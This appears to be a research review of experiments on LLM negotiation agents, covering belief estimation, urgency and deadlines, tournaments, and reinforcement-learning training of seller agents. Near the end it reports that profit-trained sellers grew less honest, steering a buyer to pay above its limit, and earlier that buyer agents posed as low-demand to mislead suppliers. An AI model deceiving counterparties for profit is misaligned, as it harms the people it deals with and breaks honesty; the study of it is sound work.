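Every round, the agents reported their estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and stance. Of the ten models with detailed figures, nine misjudged the limit by an average of 11% to 13% of the price range, and GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, by about 22%. The price range was $100, and the surplus the two sides were bargaining over was typically about $25, so an error of $12 is roughly half the surplus. An agent with that error can tell a buyer with a high limit from one with a low limit, but can't safely ask for a price just below the limit.

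The models were worse at judging stance. They identified which of three stances was correct 39% to 46% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Their stated probabilities were little or no better than guessing. They scored between 0.324 and 0.364 on a scale where lower is better, and giving each stance a one-third chance would score 0.333.

For every model except GPT-4o-mini, the overall error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. This may be partly because easy negotiations end early, which leaves more of the hard ones in the later rounds. But a negotiator that learned well from offers should still improve as it sees more of them.

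Hints in the opponent's messages reduced the agents' earnings. Some simulated opponents sent messages whose tone reflected their true stance, so that a warm message suggested a readiness to concede. Others used the same pricing rules but always sent neutral messages. All 13 models earned less against the opponents with informative messages, by 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points of the surplus, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages lead agents to concede too much. However, the neutral messages lack emotion as well as information, so the agents may be responding to friendliness without drawing any wrong conclusion from it. In a version based on real products and their Amazon price histories, the loss shrank for all 11 models tested, perhaps because a known market price gave the agents a more reliable guide.

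Zhang and colleagues then gave the agent, in each round, the correct probabilities for the opponent's limit, urgency and stance, calculated with Bayes' rule from everything the opponent had done. In another condition, they revealed the true values. They measured how much of the gap in results between the unaided agent and a reference strategy, which plans ahead using the simulation's rules, each kind of help closed.

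| Model | Closed by the correct probabilities | Closed in addition by the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% |

The reference strategy uses the same probabilities as the agents, so an ideal bargainer could gain a great deal from that information. The LLMs gained little, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. The reference strategy has an unfair advantage because it also knows how the opponent will respond to each price. Still, the agents had an accurate hint and mostly couldn't use it to make better offers.

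Knowing the opponent's true position for certain was much more useful to the three stronger models. With that knowledge, Opus 4.7 even beat the reference strategy, which has to estimate the position. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that informed suppliers lost money on bread and rice. The TERMS-Bench agents learned the opponent's urgency and stance as well as its limit, took turns making offers, used the highest reasoning settings available, and faced a program instead of another LLM. Any of these could explain the difference. The size of the gain is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the figures combine buyers with sellers, and Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere that strong agents closed only a limited part of the gap even when they could see hidden information about the simulation.

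Twelve of the 13 models got a larger share of the surplus in completed deals as sellers than as buyers, by a median of about 4 percentage points across all the models. They completed slightly fewer deals as sellers, probably because they held out for higher prices. The spread between models was about the same whether the agent or the simulation opened. An agent that didn't open could still make counteroffers here, unlike in the negotiations with a message limit of two.

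### Hints that might be false

All of these experiments give the supplier accurate hints, not rumours. The verifier confirms that a profitable price exists only when one does, the list of priorities comes from the buyer's true preferences, and the probabilities in TERMS-Bench are correct. Liang and Xu come close to an uncertain hint by giving the supplier a probability that the buyer has high demand and asking it to record its private belief about the buyer in every round. But that probability is also accurate, so the supplier never has to decide whether to trust it.

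In practice, a sales manager might tell the supplier's agent that the buyer's other source has probably dropped out. The agent would have to consider how often the manager is right, and a wrong guess could lose the sale. The closest parallel is the tone of messages in TERMS-Bench, which is reliable for some opponents but not others, and the agents don't know which kind they face. However, tone relates to the opponent's stance, not to whether the opponent has another supplier.

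In the running example, a supplier making one final offer should switch from $80 to $100 once the chance that the buyer has no rival quote passes 50%. Researchers could test this by repeating the same rumour from sources of different stated reliability and checking whether the asking price jumps at that threshold. An agent that believed every rumour would ask $100 throughout and lose many of the buyers who do have another quote. An agent that ignored rumours would ask $80 even when the source was nearly always right.

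## Experiments on urgency, deadlines and missing alternatives

A supplier that knows the buyer's price limit knows the highest price it could charge. If it knows only that the buyer is in a hurry, it has to estimate how much the buyer would pay to avoid another round. Some researchers tell both agents that the buyer's need is urgent, which tests whether the supplier can use that information. Others mention the urgency only in the buyer's prompt, so the supplier has to infer it from what the buyer says and bids. If the price doesn't rise in these experiments, the reason may be that the buyer didn't reveal its urgency.

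### Urgency that both sides know about

In the largest of these experiments, Liang and Xu announced both sides' discount factors. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier makes goods for $30 each, and a retailer resells them for $60. The two agents negotiate a quantity, which determines the total profit, and a total payment, which divides it. The retailer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40, while the supplier knows only that both are equally likely.

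The table compares the supplier's average share of the surplus with its share in an equilibrium that accounts for the retailer's secret. The prices in brackets are what these shares give in the running example, which has a cost of $60 and a limit of $100.

| Buyer's factor | Supplier's factor | Supplier's share in equilibrium | Supplier's share between LLM agents | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
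| 0.9 | 0.9 | 48.7% ($79) | 48.5% ($79) | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 75.0% ($90) | 48.7% ($79) | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 86.9% ($95) | 59.8% ($84) | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 8.6% ($63) | 29.1% ($72) | 2.82 |

When both agents were patient, the split was almost exactly what theory predicts. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 didn't help the supplier, although theory predicts a gain of 26 percentage points. At 0.4, where the buyer loses 60% of its gain with each round of delay, the supplier gained 11 points instead of the predicted 38. The agents reacted more strongly when the supplier was in a hurry. With the supplier's factor at 0.4, its share fell by 19 points, about half the predicted 40.

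These averages combine results that differed widely between models. When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini bargained, suppliers got about 74% of the surplus from the most urgent buyers, not far below the equilibrium share. When the top models of different companies bargained with each other, suppliers got only 54%. In this second group, the most urgent buyers got 35% of the surplus if they ran on GPT-5.2, 50% on Gemini-3-Pro and 53% on Qwen3-Max, compared with their equilibrium share of 13%.

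Liang and Xu calculate that four factors (patience, the model's capability tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer) together explain only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience alone explains 13.8%, which is why they report that it accounts for 90% of the explained variation. The calculation leaves out which company made the model, even though buyers averaged 40% of the surplus between OpenAI agents and 70% between Alibaba's. Announced urgency moved the split more than the other three factors did, but it is a poor predictor of how any single negotiation will end.

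The agents also lost much of the surplus by haggling. They took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium, and the buyer's urgency shortened the talks by less than one round. In the running example, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 that bargains the price down to $84 in the third round gains $16, which is worth only $2.56 after two rounds of delay. It would have gained $5 by paying $95 at once, and the supplier would also have preferred that deal.

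When Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting from the prompts, negotiations between patient agents lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but the average split hardly changed. The agents may therefore treat a discount factor partly as an instruction about how quickly to settle.

### How patient to make an agent

A firm can put any discount factor in its agent's prompt, regardless of how much delay actually costs it. Liang and Xu tested how much a firm gains by choosing this number well. They gave one agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while keeping the other agent's at 0.9, then recalculated the results using the firm's real factor. For example, if a supplier's real factor is 0.7, a $20 profit in the third round is worth 0.7² × $20 = $9.80 to it, even if its agent bargained with a factor of 0.9.

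| Firm's real factor | Best factor in a supplier's prompt | Supplier's average gain | Best factor in a buyer's prompt | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 for all nine models | $18 | 0.9 for four models, lower for five | $75 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two | $67 | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two | $41 |

Each gain is the difference between the best of the three settings and a truthful one. The surplus to be shared averaged about $1,560, so the gains were between 1% and 5% of it. A supplier should usually tell its agent to bargain patiently, even if the supplier loses money by waiting. For urgent buyers, the best prompt depended on the model. Three models did best with a prompt that overstated the buyer's patience, and two with one that overstated its desperation.

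A firm would probably see smaller gains than these in practice. Liang and Xu picked the best setting separately for each model, level of demand and opening side, using 15 negotiations per setting, so some of the chosen settings came out best by luck. The other agent's prompt also gave the changed discount factor. When a supplier's factor rose to 0.9, the buyer learned that the supplier was patient and may have conceded more for that reason. A real buyer would have to infer that patience from the supplier's behaviour.

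### Buyers that pretend to need less

The supplier did not know the retailer's demand, so a retailer expecting to sell 80 units could pose as one expecting to sell 40, hoping the supplier would ask for less money. Liang and Xu had another LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each retailer's messages and private reasoning and classify its strategy turn by turn. High-demand retailers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand retailers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3%. Theory predicts that high-demand retailers will do this more often, because only they gain by being mistaken for the other kind.

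High-demand buyer agents posed as low-demand buyers less often when they were impatient. Theory predicts the opposite, because a patient supplier that recognises an impatient buyer's high demand can take most of the buyer's gain. With the supplier's discount factor at 0.9, the rate of posing fell from 17.8% of turns when the buyer's factor was also 0.9 to 9.2% when it was 0.4. Impatient buyers more often just tried to get a good deal, without trying to influence what the supplier believed about their demand.

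One possible reason is that urgent buyers had less to fear than the theory assumes. In equilibrium, the supplier takes 87% of the surplus from a buyer with a factor of 0.4, but the LLM suppliers took only 60%. Another possibility is that the agents treated urgency as a reason to settle and didn't consider how it changed the value of a bluff. The classifications, which no human checked for accuracy, can't distinguish between these explanations.

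High-demand buyers also openly revealed their demand in 27% of turns, according to Claude Haiku 4.5's classification of their public messages alone. They withheld it in nearly half and posed as low-demand buyers in 4%. The lower rate of posing in public messages suggests that much of the posing consisted of ordering less rather than making false statements. More capable models posed more often, with rates across both kinds of buyer of 11.1% of turns for the top tier and 4.5% for the weakest. Suppliers may therefore find more capable buyer agents harder to read.

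### A buyer with nowhere else to go

No buyer in Liang and Xu's experiments had an outside option. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the alternatives in negotiations over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The study used four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against itself, and six scenarios in which one or both sides were strong or weak.

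The weak buyer lives in an apartment, has young children, and has a wife who wants a new house as soon as possible. It has found no other houses, and this seller is its only option. The strong buyer is an investor with several similar houses to choose from and no need to hurry. Both have the same $235,000 limit. In one version of each scenario, the agents also read a description of the house and the prices of three nearby sales. These are the median sale prices:

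| Model | Weak buyer, with house details | Strong buyer, with house details | Weak buyer, no details | Strong buyer, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $233,800 | $230,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $231,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,500 |
| o4-mini | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

The weak buyer paid more than the strong one in two of the eight comparisons, less in two and the same in four. Shah and colleagues conclude that LLMs ignore bargaining power.

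That conclusion goes too far for sellers facing a weak buyer. The buyer's prompt mentions its hurry and its lack of other houses, but none of the seller prompts that Shah and colleagues published does. The seller, which was neither strong nor weak itself in this scenario, could have learned of the buyer's weakness only if the buyer revealed it. A weak buyer that pays the same price as a strong one may have done what its principal would want.

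Only GPT-4.1-nano's buyers seem to have revealed their weak position through their offers. Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and used its steepest slope to measure how suddenly that side conceded. Without the house details, this model's buyers scored 0.73 when weak and 0.26 when strong, and the weak ones paid $4,000 more. A seller could notice such a sudden concession without knowing the reason for it, but we can't tell whether the seller exploited it or the buyer just raised its own bids.

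The results for sellers who knew their own position are better evidence that sellers failed to use their bargaining power. A strong seller was told that demand was high and that it had no need to sell quickly, while a weak seller was told that it wanted to sell during a recession no matter what. Their median prices were identical in seven of eight comparisons, and in the eighth the strong seller got $8,700 less. Even here, theory doesn't clearly require a higher price for the strong seller, because the limits stayed the same and the prompts didn't quantify the cost of waiting.

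The prompts also gave buyers a target price equal to the seller's true limit, $225,000, which may have pulled prices down. Without the house details, most buyers opened at that figure and three of the four models usually settled there. In an earlier study, people who bargained over the same house, with no strong or weak side, settled at a median of $230,000. The weak buyer's prompt also combines urgency with a missing alternative, so the experiment couldn't have separated their effects even if prices had moved. A better test would vary only the buyer's alternative and tell the seller about it in half of the negotiations.

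### When both agents are busy

In the 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues, busy suppliers facing busy buyers took 78% of the surplus when each side knew the other's limit. When the prompts called both agents patient instead, suppliers took 63%. In the running example, those shares correspond to prices of about $91 and $85.

Rubinstein's formula gives these splits if both sides have a discount factor of 0.28 when busy and 0.59 when patient. In his model, impatience on both sides helps whoever makes the first offer. But the agents could have produced the same pattern just by following their instructions, since the buyer received the first offer and was instructed not to hold out for the best price.

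Knowing the buyer's limit raised the busy supplier's share by about 28 percentage points, or $11 in the running example. Deng and colleagues attribute the smaller share to the buyer's superior information, but the buyer knew both limits in both conditions, and only the supplier's knowledge changed. The experiment doesn't show how much a supplier would gain from knowing that the buyer is in a hurry, because Deng and colleagues never compared a busy buyer with a patient one while keeping the supplier the same.

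### Deadlines on a real clock

A discount factor lowers a deal's value with each round, but a buyer that needs a part by three o'clock has to keep track of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can do this. Agents playing a manager and a job candidate had four, five or six minutes to negotiate seven terms, including salary, holiday and start date. Each message used up the time it would take to read aloud at 150 words per minute. Some agents learned the time limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

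With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when they saw a countdown. The countdown barely changed what the agents offered, but it made them much more willing to accept an offer.

The four-minute limit gave the agents time for enough messages to reach a deal. Their messages averaged about 93 words, which take 37 seconds to read aloud, so there was time for five or six. When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages to five or six instead, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 99% of negotiations. With four minutes and no countdown, it reached no deals in 100 negotiations.

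A simple reminder to act with urgency, repeated at every turn, worked even better than the countdown. The agents therefore didn't need to know exactly how much time was left, but they did need something to make them act on the deadline. In follow-up experiments in May 2026, the researchers told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves:

| Model | Limit stated once | Told to estimate the remaining time | Countdown |
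|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The best way to present a deadline depends on the model, and for some models the presentation made little difference. A small Qwen model reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with or without a countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached one in either condition, so its results are weak evidence about whether it can track time. Models that reasoned at length spent so much of their time reasoning that they could send only two or three messages.

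Both sides faced the same deadline and both knew it, so it gave neither an advantage. Still, the results suggest that a supplier takes a risk by waiting for an urgent buyer to give in. Sandholm and Vulkan's theory predicts that the side whose deadline comes first will concede everything at the last moment. But an LLM buyer that loses track of time might miss that moment, and the supplier would lose the sale. The supplier's agent could also lose track of time, even with the buyer's exact deadline in its prompt.

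### Working out that a buyer is in a hurry

Liang and Xu caution that their findings may not hold when one side's urgency is secret, since their prompts disclosed it. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues hide the simulated opponent's urgency and ask the agent to estimate it every round. Some of the negotiations test how well the agent adapts to time pressure.

The estimate is difficult because urgency and a high limit can produce similar bids. If a buyer bids $60 and then $70, it could be a patient buyer with a limit of $100 that moves a quarter of the way to its limit each round, or an urgent buyer with a limit of $80 that moves halfway. The patient buyer would bid $77.50 next and the urgent one $75, a difference that a little random noise could hide. A conciliatory buyer also concedes quickly in this simulation. The messages don't distinguish these cases, since their tone reflects the buyer's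 stance and not its urgency.

Zhang and colleagues' main measure of how well an agent reads its opponent averages the agent's errors about the opponent's limit, urgency and stance, so the score doesn't show whether the agent noticed the urgency. Stronger models gained a lot from learning the opponent's true position, but the researchers revealed all three together, so we can't attribute the gains to urgency alone.

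LLM agents can learn some of the other side's priorities through conversation. In the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied, even agents without a list of those priorities identified them more often than chance. A seller might learn this way that the buyer cares about fast delivery, but it would still need to know how much speed is worth to the buyer. If the supplier in the bidding example mistakes the urgent $80 buyer for the patient $100 one and holds out for $90, it loses a sale that the buyer would have closed quickly at $80.

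## Tournaments and training for profit

A supplier with no information about the buyer has to find the buyer's limit by making offers and watching the response. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament that shows which models do this well.

### The best seller opened highest

The tournament used five models released in 2025: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both seller and buyer against every model, including itself. All 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A profitable price existed for 400 of the products. Both agents could look up a product's past high and low prices, but neither knew the other's limit or whether a profitable price existed. Agents lost nothing by waiting within the ten-round limit.

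The table gives each seller's average results against all five buyers, for the 400 products with a profitable price. The concession rate is the part of the distance between the seller's current ask and its cost that it gives up in a round:

concession rate = (current ask − next ask) / (current ask − cost)

| Seller | Opening ask, as a multiple of cost | Concession rate | Share of the surplus in completed sales | Sales completed | Average share, counting failed sales as zero |
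|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 55% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 43% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 52% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 54% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 50% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |

Of the five sellers, o3 took the largest share and also completed the most sales. It opened far higher than the others and then conceded fastest. For a seller with a cost of $60, its averages imply an opening ask of $182 and a second ask of $115, slightly below the $118 to $128 at which the other four would open.

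Fast concessions alone can't explain o3's success, because Flash conceded at almost the same rate and took 19 points less of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came second, instead made an ordinary opening offer and conceded slowly, and it completed the fewest sales.

### Tracing a sequence of offers

Suppose a supplier with a cost of $60 follows o3's average pattern and plans to ask $182, $115, $85 and then $71. It meets three buyers who each open at $70. The first has a limit of $100 and closes 67% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, Flash's average as a buyer. The second has the same limit but closes only 47%, o3's average as a buyer. The third also closes 47%, but its limit is $80.

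| | Limit $100, concedes fast | Limit $100, concedes slowly | Limit $80, concedes slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's first ask | $182 | $182 | $182 |
| Buyer's first bid | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Supplier's second ask | $115 | $115 | $115 |
| Buyer's second bid | $90, accepted | $84 | $75 |
| Supplier's third ask | | $85, accepted | $85 |
| Buyer's third bid | | | $77, accepted |

Each side accepts once the other's offer is at least as good as the one it was about to make. The supplier follows the same plan every time and doesn't know any buyer's limit at the start, but it gets three different prices.

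Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's selling as price discrimination, charging buyers different prices for the same thing according to what each will pay. A high opening price leaves the seller room to come down to one each buyer will accept, and the seller can tell from the buyer's bids when to stop lowering the price.

In bargaining theory's account of screening, buyers with high limits accept early because they lose something by waiting. Here buyers lost nothing by waiting, so the $100 buyer could have stayed at $70 until the supplier came down to $71. The LLM buyers raised their bids instead, which is the only reason o3's pattern works.

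The tournament gives clearer evidence that sellers' prices depend on how strongly a buyer resists than that they depend on the buyer's limit. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Flash and 67.7% from copies of itself, equivalent to prices of about $95 and $87 in the running example. Both pairings used the same products and limits, so the difference must come from how the buyers bargained. Bergemann and colleagues also point out that o3's share stayed between 75% and 79% from the cheapest products to the most expensive. But that compares different products, and a better test would change the buyer's limit for the same product.

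### Why fast concessions hurt a buyer

As a buyer, Flash got 24.3% of the surplus, the lowest share of the five models, while o3 got 47.2%. Flash conceded unusually quickly after its first bid. Its first bids were typical, averaging 37% below the seller's ask, compared with averages of 34% to 40% for the other models.

In the example, the fast buyer would bid $70, $90 and $97 if the supplier kept refusing. A supplier that sees those bids can guess that the buyer's limit is about $100, and it has no reason to accept less than $97.

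Flash conceded readily but completed only 86.4% of its purchases, compared with 98.0% for o3. One possible reason is that a buyer that has already offered $97 has almost nothing left to offer a supplier still asking for more than $100.

Sellers could also concede too much. For the 200 products with no profitable price, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below cost in 11.5% of negotiations and Flash in 9.5%, but never got a copy of itself to do so. A supplier that wants its agent to open high and lower its price quickly therefore needs software that blocks any sale below cost.

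The prompts advised all five models to open high and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the tournament partly compares how they followed that advice. It also can't show that o3's high opening caused its high profits, because the models differ in many other ways. Testing that requires varying the opening within the same model.

### Telling the seller to open high

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with 161 products from Craigslist. The seller's target price was higher than the buyer's. In one condition, the seller's prompt told it to start above its target but didn't specify how far. In another, the buyer's prompt also warned it that the seller would do this. Each model bargained with itself 322 times per condition.

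The table converts their scores into a position between the two targets, where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

| Model | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The instruction raised the price for all four models. Warning the buyer reversed only part of the increase, between about a sixth (GPT-4o) and half (Qwen2.5). Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers against a fixed seller, and found that a high opening price affected them less.

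This is better evidence of cause and effect than the tournament, though the instruction may also have made sellers less willing to concede later. The buyers' prompts gave them a target but no reservation price, so they had no price limit. The models are also old. But o3, a reasoning model, still gave up about two thirds of the surplus as a buyer when the seller, also o3, opened with a high price, so reasoning doesn't remove the seller's advantage.

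### Training by imitation, then by reward

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. These are their results as sellers against GPT-4.1, with the last column calculated from the other two:

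| Model | Training stage | Sales completed | Share of the surplus in completed sales | Average share, counting failed sales as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | After imitation | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | After reinforcement learning | 78% | 32% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | After imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
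| Qwen3-14B | After reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |

Imitation training made the sellers hold out for a better price, which lost them sales. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The sellers showed the same pattern against o3-mini, which was not used in their training.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which has four parts:

reward = 0.5 × (share of messages in the right format) + 0.5 × (share of commands that run) + 0.5 × (consistency of offers) + (share of the surplus)

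The last part is zero if there is no sale. Suppose a seller has a cost of $60, the buyer's limit is $100, and the seller gets full marks for format, commands and consistency. It then earns these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No sale | 1.5 |
| Sale at $55, below cost | 1.5 |
| Sale at $64 | 1.6 |
| Sale at $84 | 2.1 |

The training method compares eight attempts at the same negotiation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If several attempts fail because the seller held out, a low-priced sale at $64 can score above average, so the seller learns to close deals. It doesn't learn to avoid losses, because a loss-making sale at $55 scores the same as walking away. When no profitable price existed, the 8B seller sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4% again after reinforcement learning.

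This explanation fits the 14B model, which was losing half its sales after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised its average share from 29% to 40%. The explanation doesn't fit the 8B model, whose average share fell from 43% to 25% even though the reward includes that share. Some other part of the training must have pushed its prices down, but results from two small models and a single training opponent aren't enough to identify which part.

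### Training a seller that knows the buyer's limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a simpler reward for the seller, which received its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no sale. The seller, also based on Qwen3-8B, knew the buyer's exact limit during training. The buyer was an untrained copy of the same model that knew only a range for the seller's cost. The researchers tried two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they restrict each update to the model.

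They then tested the trained sellers with all four combinations of knowledge. The changes below are relative to an untrained seller and are given as a percentage of the surplus. The profit figures appear to count failed sales as zero.

| Who knows the other's limit | Price, GRPO | Price, CISPO | Seller's profit, GRPO | Seller's profit, CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +37 | +48 | +37 | +30 |
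| Only the seller | +35 | +47 | +31 | +18 |
| Only the buyer | +33 | +43 | −6 | −4 |
| Neither | +48 | +49 | −10 | −28 |

The trained sellers raised prices whether or not they knew the buyer's limit, but made more profit only when they knew it. When they didn't, they lost more profit from missed sales than they gained from higher prices. The published profit figures don't exactly match the figures for completed sales, so the direction of the profit changes is more reliable than their size.

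Training therefore produced an informed seller that profits under the same rules under which larger untrained models did poorly. But it didn't really fix the problem those models had, because the 8B seller already took more than half of the surplus before training.

Some of the profit also came from a buyer that negotiated poorly. The CISPO seller's average price was 102.5% of the way from its cost to the buyer's limit, or $101 in the running example. Under the midpoint rule, the buyer must often have bid above its limit to produce that average. The seller's reward also kept rising as the price passed the limit, so a sale at $104 scored 1.1. Software that blocked bids above the buyer's limit would have prevented these sales.

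### What profit training did to honesty

The trained sellers also became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. The untrained model averages about 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, and training lowered the informed seller's score by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. Both GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2, acting as judges, rated the sellers less honest after training, including for goods costing up to $10,000. The training used only goods costing less than $10.

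The seller's messages did more to keep the buyer in the talks than to raise the price. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages, the informed seller trained with CISPO got equally high prices, but its rate of completed sales fell from 76% to 30%.

A trained seller's wording could be quite bland. In a negotiation over a bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. The seller said it was looking for a fair price that would benefit both parties and asked for $7.00. The buyer paid $6.50, which was $0.33 above its limit.

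That seller came from another training run, in which one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. This training favoured sellers overall, but not when only the seller knew the other side's limit, where the price changed by +1% of the surplus with GRPO and −4% with CISPO. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the price rose by 19% and 22% of the surplus, respectively. The informed seller's large gains against an untrained buyer therefore disappeared once the buyer had the same training.

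Joint training also destroyed some of the surplus, because more negotiations ended without a sale. The largest loss, 14% of the surplus, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. When it bargained with itself, the loss was at most 8%. (The paper's main text attributes the 14% to the model bargaining with itself, but its detailed results don't support that.)

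### Finding the best of several buyers

A supplier often has more than one potential buyer and must also work out which would pay the most. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller based on Qwen3-30B to do this. The seller had one product and three buyers, and could send seven messages in total, at most three to any one buyer. The buyers couldn't see each other's conversations. One could pay 40% to 55% of the list price, one 65% to 80%, and one 100% to 115%. All three opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first bids revealed almost nothing about what they could pay.

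The seller's reward was

(price − cost) / (list price − cost)

up to a maximum of 1. It got 0 for no sale and −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost, so walking away was clearly better than selling at a loss.

The seller improved in stages over 72 training updates. In the first 12, it almost stopped making offers below cost. By the 30th, it was completing more sales, but still at prices close to cost. After that, it learned to raise its prices and to sell to the buyer with the most money.

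In one test, the list price was $34.99, the seller's cost was $18.75, and the three buyers' limits were $17.64, $38.37 and $25.83. The trained seller asked all three for $34.99. The second buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted, capturing 70% of the gap between its cost and that buyer's limit. Before training, the same model had sold the product for $19.00 to the first buyer it spoke to.

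Liu and colleagues used 128 new products to compare the trained seller with 12 other models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to high. They then ran a harder test with five buyers, nine messages, less predictable budgets and unrestricted opening bids.

| Test | Seller | Average reward | Sales completed | Sales that went to the buyer with the highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
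| Three buyers, as in training | Trained 30B model | 0.58 | 83% | 99.5% |
| Three buyers, as in training | GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 68% | 38% |
| Five unfamiliar buyers | Trained 30B model | 0.54 | 71% | 71% |
| Five unfamiliar buyers | GPT-5.1 | 0.40 | 95% | 47% |

In the first test, GPT-5.1 contacted an average of 2.94 of the three buyers, while the trained seller contacted 2.47. GPT-5.1's problem was that it settled too early for a buyer with less to spend, not that it contacted too few.

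The first test suited the trained seller's method unusually well. Only the richest buyer could pay the list price, so a seller could tell the buyers apart by asking each of them for that price and watching whose bids kept rising. The buyers in the harder test were less easy to tell apart, and the trained seller's lead shrank. It still earned the most by holding out for high prices, but it lost almost three in ten sales.

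The opening bids in the harder test also revealed more about buyers' limits. The buyer with the highest limit made the highest opening bid 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 without reasoning contacted only 1.11 buyers on average, yet 69% of its sales went to the buyer with the highest limit.

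## Tests of buyer agents: concealment, bluffing and leaks

A buyer with no alternative does best if the supplier never finds out, but the prompt given to the buyer's agent often mentions this weakness. Several experiments test whether agents keep such facts to themselves and whether they gain by lying about them.

### Guessing a budget from the conversation

Alavi and Nozari had a buyer agent shop for wireless headphones by talking with a seller agent for up to four turns. In half of the conversations, the buyer's prompt gave a maximum budget and told it to keep that figure strictly confidential. In the other half, the prompt only described the consumer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers assigned each description a limit. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Claude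 Haiku 4.5 played every role, and there were 60 conversations for each row and condition below.

| Buyer's limit | Average estimate, confidential budget | Average estimate, description only |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $111 | $88 |
| $100 | $155 | $104 |
| $150 | $185 | $163 |
| $200 | $185 | $260 |
| $300 | $211 | $377 |
| $500 | $222 | $510 |

The main measure is how much the estimate rises when the limit rises by a dollar. The estimate rose by 21 cents when the agent had a confidential budget and by $1.00 when it had only a description. An agent told to hide a number it knew therefore revealed much less than one that had never seen a number.

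The second kind of agent revealed information about its principal by shopping as that person would. The student's agent expressed concern about going from $50 to $90, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and didn't object to a $400 pair. When the researchers removed occupations, possessions and other personal details from the transcripts, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. When they instead rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, it rose by 85 cents.

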